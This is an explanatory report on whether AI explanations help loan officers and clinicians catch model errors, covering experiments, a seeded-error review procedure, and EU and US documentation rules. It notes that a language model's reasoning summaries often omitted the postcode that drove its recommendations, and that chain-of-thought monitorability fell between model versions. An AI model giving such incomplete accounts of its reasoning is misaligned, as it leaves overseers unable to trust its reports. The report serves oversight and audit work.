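Medical experiments have tested more directly whether an explanation protects people from a bad model. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 US hospital clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without a model, they were right 73.0% of the time.

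| Model | Change in accuracy, prediction only | Change in accuracy, prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps highlighted the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the model. One biased model predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, so clinicians could have seen from its heat maps that it was relying on the wrong features. The biased models lowered clinicians' performance by 11 points. Adding heat maps recovered only about two of those points, a difference that could be due to chance, and the clinicians would still have done better without a model.

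*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of explaining an AI's advice in an experiment with 220 physicians. One marked the suspicious area on the patient's X-ray, and the other showed typical images of the diagnosis for comparison. When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with the marked area and 85.3% with the typical images. When the advice was wrong, those figures fell to 23.6% and 26.1%. The marked area made correct advice more convincing but did not help physicians reject wrong advice.

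### Recruiters

General knowledge of AI may not help reviewers understand explanations either. *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025) describes an experiment in which 410 HR managers in Germany compared an ordinary recruitment dashboard with versions that added important features, counterfactuals or a summary of the model's criteria. Managers with higher AI literacy scored lower on objective understanding of the screens. This is a correlation, and understanding a screen is different from making a good hiring decision. Still, an employer should not assume that a general AI course will prepare its recruiters, and can test them on the screens they will use.

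### Chains of thought and summaries

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, came closest to asking whether written reasoning helps people accept correct answers and reject wrong ones. They recruited high school graduates to judge a language model's answers to difficult maths, physics and chemistry exam questions. Most participants could follow the subject but not solve the questions. Each condition had 25 people, who each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

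| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| An argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| A reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| The full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

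In the study by Palod and colleagues, showing people the full chain of thought raised their acceptance of correct answers and left their acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged. With either the summary or the two-sided arguments, people accepted slightly more correct answers and slightly fewer wrong ones than with the answer alone. These results do not quite support the paper's conclusion that chains of thought persuade people whether or not the answer is correct, and that only the two-sided arguments really helped. The one-sided argument fits that conclusion best, since it led people to accept more answers of both kinds.

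The differences on wrong answers are also small. With the best format, people accepted about seven fewer wrong answers per hundred than when they saw the answer alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a study of this size. Even with that format, they accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

Their ratings of the explanations were misleading too. When people called a chain of thought helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, but only 55.8% of their judgements were right, compared with 66.7% when they called it unhelpful. A lender therefore should not judge an explanation by asking its officers whether they found it helpful.

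Commercial products usually display summaries, which *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) tested on a larger scale. In the experiment, 559 people answered ten logic questions like those in the US law school admission test, with help from a language model that got five right.

| Result | Answer only | Reasoning summary | Full chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
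| People's own estimate of their score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust, on a scale of 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

Summaries raised trust without improving performance. People who saw the full chain of thought scored significantly lower than the others, although they thought they had done about as well. In every group, people were slightly more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, and neither format widened that gap.

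The result for summaries is more reliable than the result for full chains of thought. GPT-5 provided both the answers alone and the summaries, but a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, provided the full chains of thought, and people had to press a button to see its final answer. The researchers chose questions on which the two models performed equally well, but the smaller model's writing or the button could still have lowered the scores.

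Layout can also affect how easily people find mistakes. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) gave 50 people recruited in university classes the same reasoning in six formats, some with a deliberate error in one step.

| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on correct reasoning | Errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
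| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| One of several chains, chosen by majority vote | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan followed by solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| Reusable template | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

More people preferred the plan than any other format, but they located far fewer errors with it than with plain text. Preference was not always a bad guide, since plain text tied for second place. The false alarm rates are less certain because each person judged each format only once in this part of the study, and the difference between the best and worst rates is about three false alarms. Finding a faulty step is also easier to test than rejecting a bad loan recommendation, where every step may look reasonable.

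### When an explanation makes checking easier

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) argues that explanations improve decisions only when they let people verify the recommendation. A route drawn through a maze does this, because anyone can follow it and see whether it reaches the exit. Most explanations of predictions can't be checked this way. A loan officer who sees that a missed payment contributed 20 points learns what the model used, but not whether the applicant really missed the payment.

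Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five experiments, 731 people did maze tasks with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve alone but the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. They made little difference on easy mazes, where people could check the answer without them. Explanations that took more effort to use were less effective, and people relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more for being right. People seem to weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. A lender that rewards officers only for the number of files they finish therefore discourages them from checking.

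For the loan applicant, a useful explanation would link "missed payment" to the bank record behind it. If the file also contains a letter from the bank saying the payment arrived on time, the officer can find the error in a minute and approve the loan. The link makes the facts easier to check, but not the prediction, because nobody can look up whether an applicant will repay a loan.

Sources can help with language models in the same way. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes earlier research in which explanations generally increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, but sources that people could check reduced reliance on incorrect ones.

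Long chains of thought are harder to check, and some researchers have built tools to help. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller et al., 2025) turns them into interactive diagrams. Eighteen people understood the reasoning better, and with less effort, from the diagrams than from the raw text. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan et al., 2026) introduces ReasonDiag, a tool that goes further by flagging suspect steps. It finds them by searching the web for evidence and testing the logic. Sixteen people interviewed about ReasonDiag found it useful.

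Neither result shows that a loan officer would reject more wrong recommendations. ReasonDiag flags a factual claim when it finds no sources for it or when the sources conflict, so it could flag many true statements about a private loan file. A lender would have to connect such a tool to its own records.

### Making the reviewer decide first

Another approach is to make people think before they see the model's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to replace ingredients in meals to cut carbohydrates, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Some had to choose before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and explanation immediately.

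People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also helped more when people enjoyed demanding thinking than when they did not, so a lender cannot expect every loan officer to benefit equally.

Fernandes and colleagues also recommend asking people for their own reasoning first. The button in their full chain-of-thought condition was meant to encourage this, but that group performed worst. People had already read the model's reasoning when they reached the button, so they were not forming an independent view. A loan officer should record her decision before she sees the model's recommendation or reasoning.

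Deciding first takes time. If it adds three minutes to each file, an officer who reviews 40 files a day loses two hours. Other ways of reducing overreliance also have drawbacks. *PaperTrail* describes experiments in which highlighting uncertain words or removing the direct answer reduced overreliance, but often slowed people down and did not reliably improve their ability to judge when to rely on the model. A simple, permanent disclaimer could also be effective and takes much less time.

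### A review procedure

To support the oversight that Article 14 of the AI Act requires, a lender can organise the review of each file in five steps:

1. The officer reads the application and supporting documents without the model's output.
2. She records a provisional decision and her main reason for it.
3. The software displays the recommendation, with each reason linked to the evidence for it.
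4. It also displays the strongest point against the recommendation, such as "without the missed payment, this applicant would qualify".
5. The officer makes a final decision and explains any change.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) used a similar order in a loan experiment. People judged each application from 11 facts, then saw the AI's advice and could change their decisions. By recording both decisions, the lender can count how often officers corrected a mistake after seeing the advice and how often they abandoned a correct decision. The evidence for including a point against the recommendation in step 4 is weaker, because the benefit of two-sided arguments in the exam experiment may have been due to chance.

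The lender also has to choose which files officers review. If they review only refusals, they will never find a wrongful approval. If they review only cases where the model is uncertain, they will miss the mistakes it makes with high confidence. A reasonable selection is all refusals, all approvals close to the cut-off and a random sample of the other approvals. If this is too much work, the lender can use the full five steps for refusals and a quicker review for the rest.

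To find out whether the procedure works, the lender needs some recommendations that it knows are wrong. It cannot get these from ordinary refusals, because nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid. It can instead seed the officers' work with closed files that contain an established error, such as the missed payment that the bank's letter disproves. A few rules make the test more realistic:

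- Use the explanations that the system really produces for these files. For a language model, include different faults in the reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested reasoning that was incomplete, inconsistent or invented, and also varied how confident it sounded.
- Include mistakes the model makes with high confidence as well as low. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) combined both levels of confidence with correct and wrong recommendations in a loan experiment.
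- Tell officers that the lender uses seeded files, but not which ones they are, and make sure that no seeded decision reaches a real applicant.
- Keep seeded errors rare. Officers who know that half of the recommendations are wrong will be more suspicious than usual. At 2% of files, though, it takes 5,000 reviews to collect 100 results.

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, recommends comparing at least four arrangements: a person alone, a person with the model's prediction, a person with the prediction and reasons linked to evidence, and a system that can defer to the person or ask for more information. The experiment with biased medical models showed that the person alone is an essential comparison.

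Whoever judges the results should not know which reviewers had explanations. *Better Together* (2025) randomised whether recruiters saw an AI interview report, and the hiring managers who later interviewed the candidates did not know which recruiters had seen it.

### A test with 100 seeded errors

Suppose a lender prepares 200 files on which the model recommends refusal, wrongly in 100 and correctly in the other 100. The lender assigns each file at random to two officers. Both see the recommendation, but only one sees the explanation.

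| Result | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals caught, out of 100 | 60 | 50 |
| Correct refusals upheld, out of 100 | 85 | 95 |
| Correct decisions overall | 72.5% | 72.5% |

Loan officers who saw the explanation accepted more recommendations, both correct and incorrect. Their detection rate, the share of seeded errors they caught, fell from 60% to 50%. A lender that looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that the explanation made no difference.

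The fall could be due to chance. Suppose officers caught 22 of the errors only without the explanation and 12 only with it. McNemar's test then gives z = (22 − 12) / √34 = 1.7, which is not significant. The lender would need about 265 seeded errors for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. If the rise in correct refusals came from 13 files upheld only with the explanation and three upheld only without it, z would be 2.5, so the evidence for that rise is stronger. The test treats every review as independent, so the lender should spread the files over many officers.

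A test with equal numbers of correct and wrong recommendations is convenient but unlike normal work. Suppose that of 1,000 real recommendations to refuse, 40 are wrong, and officers perform as they did in the test.

| Result per 1,000 recommended refusals | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals that stand | 16 | 20 |
| Correct refusals overturned | 144 | 48 |
| Override rate | 16.8% | 6.8% |

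With the explanation, officers make 68 wrong decisions instead of 160. They approve 96 fewer loans that should have been refused, which benefits the lender, but they wrongly refuse four more applicants. The lender has to decide how to weigh these two kinds of error, and it should not consider only its own losses.

The override rate cannot show whether officers are catching errors. It is

override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × (1 − a)

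where e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, d is the detection rate and a is the share of correct recommendations that officers uphold. With the explanation, this is 0.04 × 0.50 + 0.96 × 0.05 = 6.8%. Officers who caught no errors at all but overturned about 7% of correct refusals would have the same override rate.

A high override rate does not necessarily show good judgement either. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites research on 15 service companies in which managers who appeared to make more exceptions to a hiring test's recommendations had worse hires on average. This is only an association, but it is consistent with many overrides replacing correct recommendations with wrong decisions.

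A lender should therefore read override rates alongside the results from seeded files. If an officer overrides few recommendations and catches few seeded errors, she may be approving the model's output without checking it. If she overrides few and catches most of the errors, the model may be right most of the time. The lender should also compare how often officers catch errors for different groups of applicants. If officers catch 70% of wrongful refusals for men and 45% for women, human review is adding a disparity that a test of the model alone would miss.

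## Recording explanations in technical documentation

An auditor can check the explanation for a refused loan a year later only if the lender recorded how it produced the explanation. The EU's AI Act lists what the technical documentation of a high-risk system must contain, while US bank guidance leaves most of the contents to the bank. Neither sets a format for recording explanations, so the lender has to design its own.

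### Annex IV and the instructions for use

Annex IV of the AI Act sets out the contents of the technical documentation. The provider must write it before putting a high-risk system on the market or into service, and keep it for ten years afterwards. These parts concern explanations:

- the general logic of the system, the main design choices and the reasons for them
- an assessment of the technical measures that users need to interpret the output
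- the testing methods and results, with dated and signed reports
- the system's limitations, including its accuracy for particular groups
- the harmonised standards that the provider applied, or what it did instead

Annex IV does not require explanations of individual decisions. For the loan formula, the first item would include the formula, the cut-off of 40 and the lender's reason for adding ten points when an applicant has both high debts and a missed payment.

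The instructions for use, which Article 13 requires, are written for the organisation that uses the system. Authorities can demand the technical documentation, but the provider does not have to publish it. A lender that builds its own scoring model needs both documents. Under Article 25, a lender that uses a general-purpose language model to assess creditworthiness may also become the provider of a high-risk system, so it cannot count on the model's developer to write the technical documentation.

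### European and international standards

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported on 2 December that the Commission had cited the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286. This standard covers quality management, so it creates no presumption about transparency or human oversight.

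The standards on transparency and human oversight are still drafts. The transparency draft, prEN 18229-2, contains requirements and guidance for providers in any sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives 7 October 2026 as the closing date of Germany's public consultation on the human oversight draft, prEN 18229-3. prEN 18229-1 now covers only logging, but older documents may cite it for transparency and human oversight too, because an earlier plan listed by the Serbian standards institute ISS put all three subjects in one part.

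Outsiders may find it hard to follow the development of EU standards for AI. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Commission was asked on 27 November to make the process more open.

ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international technical specification from 2025, describes what different groups need from explanations and which explainability methods can help at each stage of a system's life. A lender can use the specification to justify its choice of method, but it is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act and does not set minimum requirements for a SHAP calculation.

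### US guidance after SR 11-7

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 US guidance on model risk that many papers on explainable credit models still cite. The other two federal bank regulators issued the same text.

SR 26-2 says little about explanations. It mentions "interpretability measures" as one way to assess whether a model's design is sound. It also says that adequate documentation supports risk management, but does not list what the documents should contain. It is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can act on legal violations or unsafe practices.

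The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its own handbook booklet on model risk the same day (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the OCC had told banks in that booklet to determine whether hard-to-evaluate models were explainable enough for their intended use.

SR 26-2 also excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical theory behind it. If the lender chose the points in its formula by hand, the guidance might not apply. Either way, Regulation B requires the lender to give applicants accurate reasons.

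Generative AI is outside SR 26-2 too, so the lender's language model is not covered. In November, the OCC (2026) published a separate framework for its examiners that covers credit decisions and has a component on documentation and auditability. It calls the technology "Super Intelligence", the term now used in a presidential order. The framework imposes no new requirements, but it suggests what examiners may ask. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists the ability to explain or trace outputs among the factors examiners may consider when assessing risk. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* adds records sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions.

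Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group has published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers for examining AI.

### What supervisors say about SHAP and LIME

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues wrote their paper for the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, which advises supervisors but does not make rules for banks. They list five limitations of explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME. A lender can respond to each one in its documentation:

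| Limitation | What the lender can record |
|---|---|
| The explanation may not match how the model decided | Results of rerunning the model on changed files |
| Small changes in the input can produce a very different explanation | Results of repeated runs |
| The explanation may not hold for a wider population | The applicants it covers |
| No accepted measure shows whether it is correct or complete | The pass marks, and when the lender set them |
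| A misleading explanation can look plausible | The intended reader, and any tests with such readers |

For critical decisions, the paper suggests that supervisors could require either an interpretable model or several explanation methods. They could also require a bank to justify a complex model by comparing its performance with that of a simpler one.

Where a complex model still falls short, the paper would allow a waiver if the model performs clearly and significantly better and the "explainability gap" is limited. The bank would have to add safeguards, such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and an automatic mechanism that stops the model in extreme conditions. Supervisors could restrict the use of such models for calculating capital requirements to certain types of risk.

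A supervisor would probably struggle to apply the waiver, because the paper says there is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct. The safeguards also protect the bank better than the applicant. Even if the model is stable and accurate, she may not get the reasons the law entitles her to, and a waiver from a bank supervisor would not remove the duty to give them.

Insurance supervisors, whose guidance the paper summarises, prefer simpler models where the risks are high or the explanation tools are too limited. They also suggest using complex models only to challenge or fine-tune traditional ones. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter about models bought from other companies, which a firm must not treat as fit for purpose unless it fully understands them. A strict reading of that rule could exclude all commercial language models, since customers do not know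 how developers trained them.

CDBF, a Swiss banking law centre, advises banks to document their approach to explainability with real use cases and to justify any exemption they grant to a system.

### Misleading evidence in a model file

A SHAP chart does not prove that a model is sound. Suppose someone types 50 instead of 5 for a new account in the loan formula. The applicant scores 105, and her contributions against the baseline with no marks are 25, 20 and 50. These add up to the 95-point gap between her score and the baseline, and repeating the calculation gives the same result. But the formula would refuse everyone with a new account. Comparing its scores with repayments on past loans could expose the mistake, which is why SR 26-2 treats that comparison as a separate part of validation.

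Uddin and Aziz come close to this misuse when they call their XGBoost explanations "well-suited for regulatory documentation under SR 11-7" because of their near-perfect stability. Stability is worth recording, but it does not show whether the model should have learned what it did, and a chart of the explanations cannot show what causes borrowers to repay. Google, a vendor with a commercial interest, similarly argued under the old guidance that explanations of specific outputs may be insufficient to establish that a whole model is fit for purpose.

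Another common mistake is using a global ranking as the reason for one decision. A global ranking usually averages the size of each feature's contributions over many people. For the 100 past applicants in the earlier notice example, those averages are 3.9 for the debt ratio, 3.4 for the missed payment and 2.4 for the new account. Suppose the lender lowers its cut-off to 25 and refuses an applicant with a missed payment and a new account but no high debts. The global ranking puts debt first, although debt counted in his favour, since his contributions are −2.6 for debt, 13.6 for the missed payment and 3 for the new account.

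Percentages can mislead in a similar way. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote an example from insurance supervisors in which driving history had a "40% impact" on a premium. In the loan example, debt's share of the gap falls from 50% to zero if the baseline applicant also has high debts. A model file should therefore record the baseline next to each percentage.

An audit log records events, such as which model version ran, what input it received, what it returned and who approved the result. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* describes a draft standard for recording such events in a common structure. A reasoning summary does not reliably include this information, so it can be one field in the log but cannot replace it.

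A single score for the whole file is a poor substitute for separate results. *TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) describes an audit of a fraud detection system that was 98.46% accurate but could not explain 23% of its decisions to the required standard. The paper proposes a score that counts the decisions for which no method gives a good enough explanation. The rate was 62% among high-value decisions, which the overall figure hid, so it is useful to track those decisions separately.

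But his score combines SHAP's coverage, its agreement with LIME and its stability over time, none of which directly tests faithfulness. The evidence also comes from one case study by one author, and its numbers are not very consistent. A trend line that rises by 0.8 percentage points a week and reaches 25% in week 50 would have started at −15%. The paper also says that Article 13 has been enforced since 2 August 2026, but for credit scoring it applies from December 2027.

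### A model entry for the scoring formula

The entry below is for the original formula and its cut-off of 40.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Risk score, version 1.0 |
| Output explained | The score, not the decision |
| Method | Exact Shapley values, in-house script, version 1.2 |
| Baseline | The last 100 applicants, average score 16; the lender keeps a copy of their data |
| Sampling choice | Marginal, with all missing values taken from the same person |
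| Sample size and seed | All 8 coalitions and all 100 people, so no seed; seeds 1 to 20 for the repeat check |
| Reference result | For an applicant with all three marks: debt ratio 23, missed payment 18, new account 3 |
| Known failures | The order of the first two reasons depends on the comparison group; the scores do not show what would reverse a refusal |
| Intended reader | Loan officers and auditors; applicants receive reason codes instead |

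The lender sets the pass marks before it runs the checks:

| Check | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Contributions equal the score minus the group average | 44 = 60 − 16: pass |
| New random samples of 100 from the same group, with replacement | Same order in at least 19 of 20 | 20 of 20: pass |
| Comparison with approved applicants who scored 30 or 35 | Same order | Debt ratio 6, missed payment 20: fail |
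| Rerun without each factor in the notice | The decision changes | Approved without either one: pass |

The failed check stays in the entry, along with the lender's response. Here, the lender decides to say in its notices that the debt ratio and missed payment together led to the refusal, without ranking them.

### A model entry for the language model

The second entry has to cover the prompt and the displayed text as well as the model.

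| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | The provider's exact version name, not a label such as "latest"; all settings |
| Prompt | Version 4, which leaves out the applicant's postcode |
| Text kept | The reasoning summary and the answer, in separate fields; the full chain of thought is available only in encrypted form |
| Permitted use | Officers may use the text to find points to check, but may not copy it into a notice |
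| Known failures | Summaries often omit an influence; the lender does not know which version of the summariser wrote them |
| Intended reader | Loan officers and auditors |
| Retest triggers | A new model version, prompt, setting or summariser; a failed weekly check; six months since the last test |

The lender tested pairs of its own files that differed in one attribute. It tested two attributes, so it divided the 5% significance level by two, which gives a critical z value of 2.24.

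| Test | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 1,000 pairs, prompt version 4 | z between −2.24 and 2.24 | 22 changes one way, 18 the other, z = 0.6: pass |
| Postcode, 1,000 pairs, prompt version 3 | z between −2.24 and 2.24 | 190 changes one way, 10 the other, z = 12.7: fail |
| Summary gives the postcode as a reason when it changed the recommendation | At least 90% | 45 of 200: fail |

About 20 of the 200 changes in the postcode test were probably due to chance. Even if all 45 mentions came from the other 180, the summaries disclosed the postcode in only 25% of those cases. The lender responded to the two failures by removing the postcode from the prompt and barring officers from treating summaries as complete. The entry should also state that the test for sex would probably miss a gap of less than about two percentage points.

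Providers may change a model or its summariser without the lender noticing, so each week the lender reruns 50 fixed files and compares the recommendations with the recorded ones. In the test for sex, 4% of recommendations changed, mostly by chance. At that rate, seven or more of the 50 recommendations would change by chance in fewer than one week in 200, so the lender retests if at least seven change.

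### What system cards add

Developers' system cards, such as those for Claude Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra, also report tests of a model's reasoning. Developers can run these tests on the full chain of thought, which the lender cannot read.

The cards cannot replace the lender's entry, because they do not cover the lender's prompt, its applicants or the summaries its officers see. They are most useful as a warning. For example, a lender planning to move from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra would learn from the card that monitorability had fallen, so its earlier results might not apply to the new model. The lender should file the card with the entry and note which of the card's tests used text that its staff never receive.

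### How an auditor would rerun the entries

For the scoring formula, the auditor recalculates the reference result using the stored baseline data and the script. The calculation is exact, so any difference from 23, 18 and 3 beyond rounding is a failure. The auditor then repeats the four checks, including the one that failed, because an unexplained change in a result also means the entry is out of date.

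Next, the auditor draws 60 refusal notices at random and reruns each applicant's file. A notice fails if it names a factor that did not contribute to the refusal, or leaves out one whose removal alone would have changed the decision. If 5% of all notices would fail, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one.

The language model will not produce the same text twice, so the auditor compares rates instead of wording. If rerunning the 1,000 pairs for sex gives 41 changes in one direction and 17 in the other, z is 3.2 and the model fails, even though it passed the lender's own test. The auditor should also test an attribute the lender did not choose, such as writing style, and check that the stored summaries are the ones officers saw at the time.

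If the provider has withdrawn the model version, nobody can repeat the tests. The auditor can still examine the stored inputs, outputs and test results, but should record the entry as unverified. If the lender is by then using a newer version and relying on the old results, that is a failure, because the lender should have retested when the version changed.
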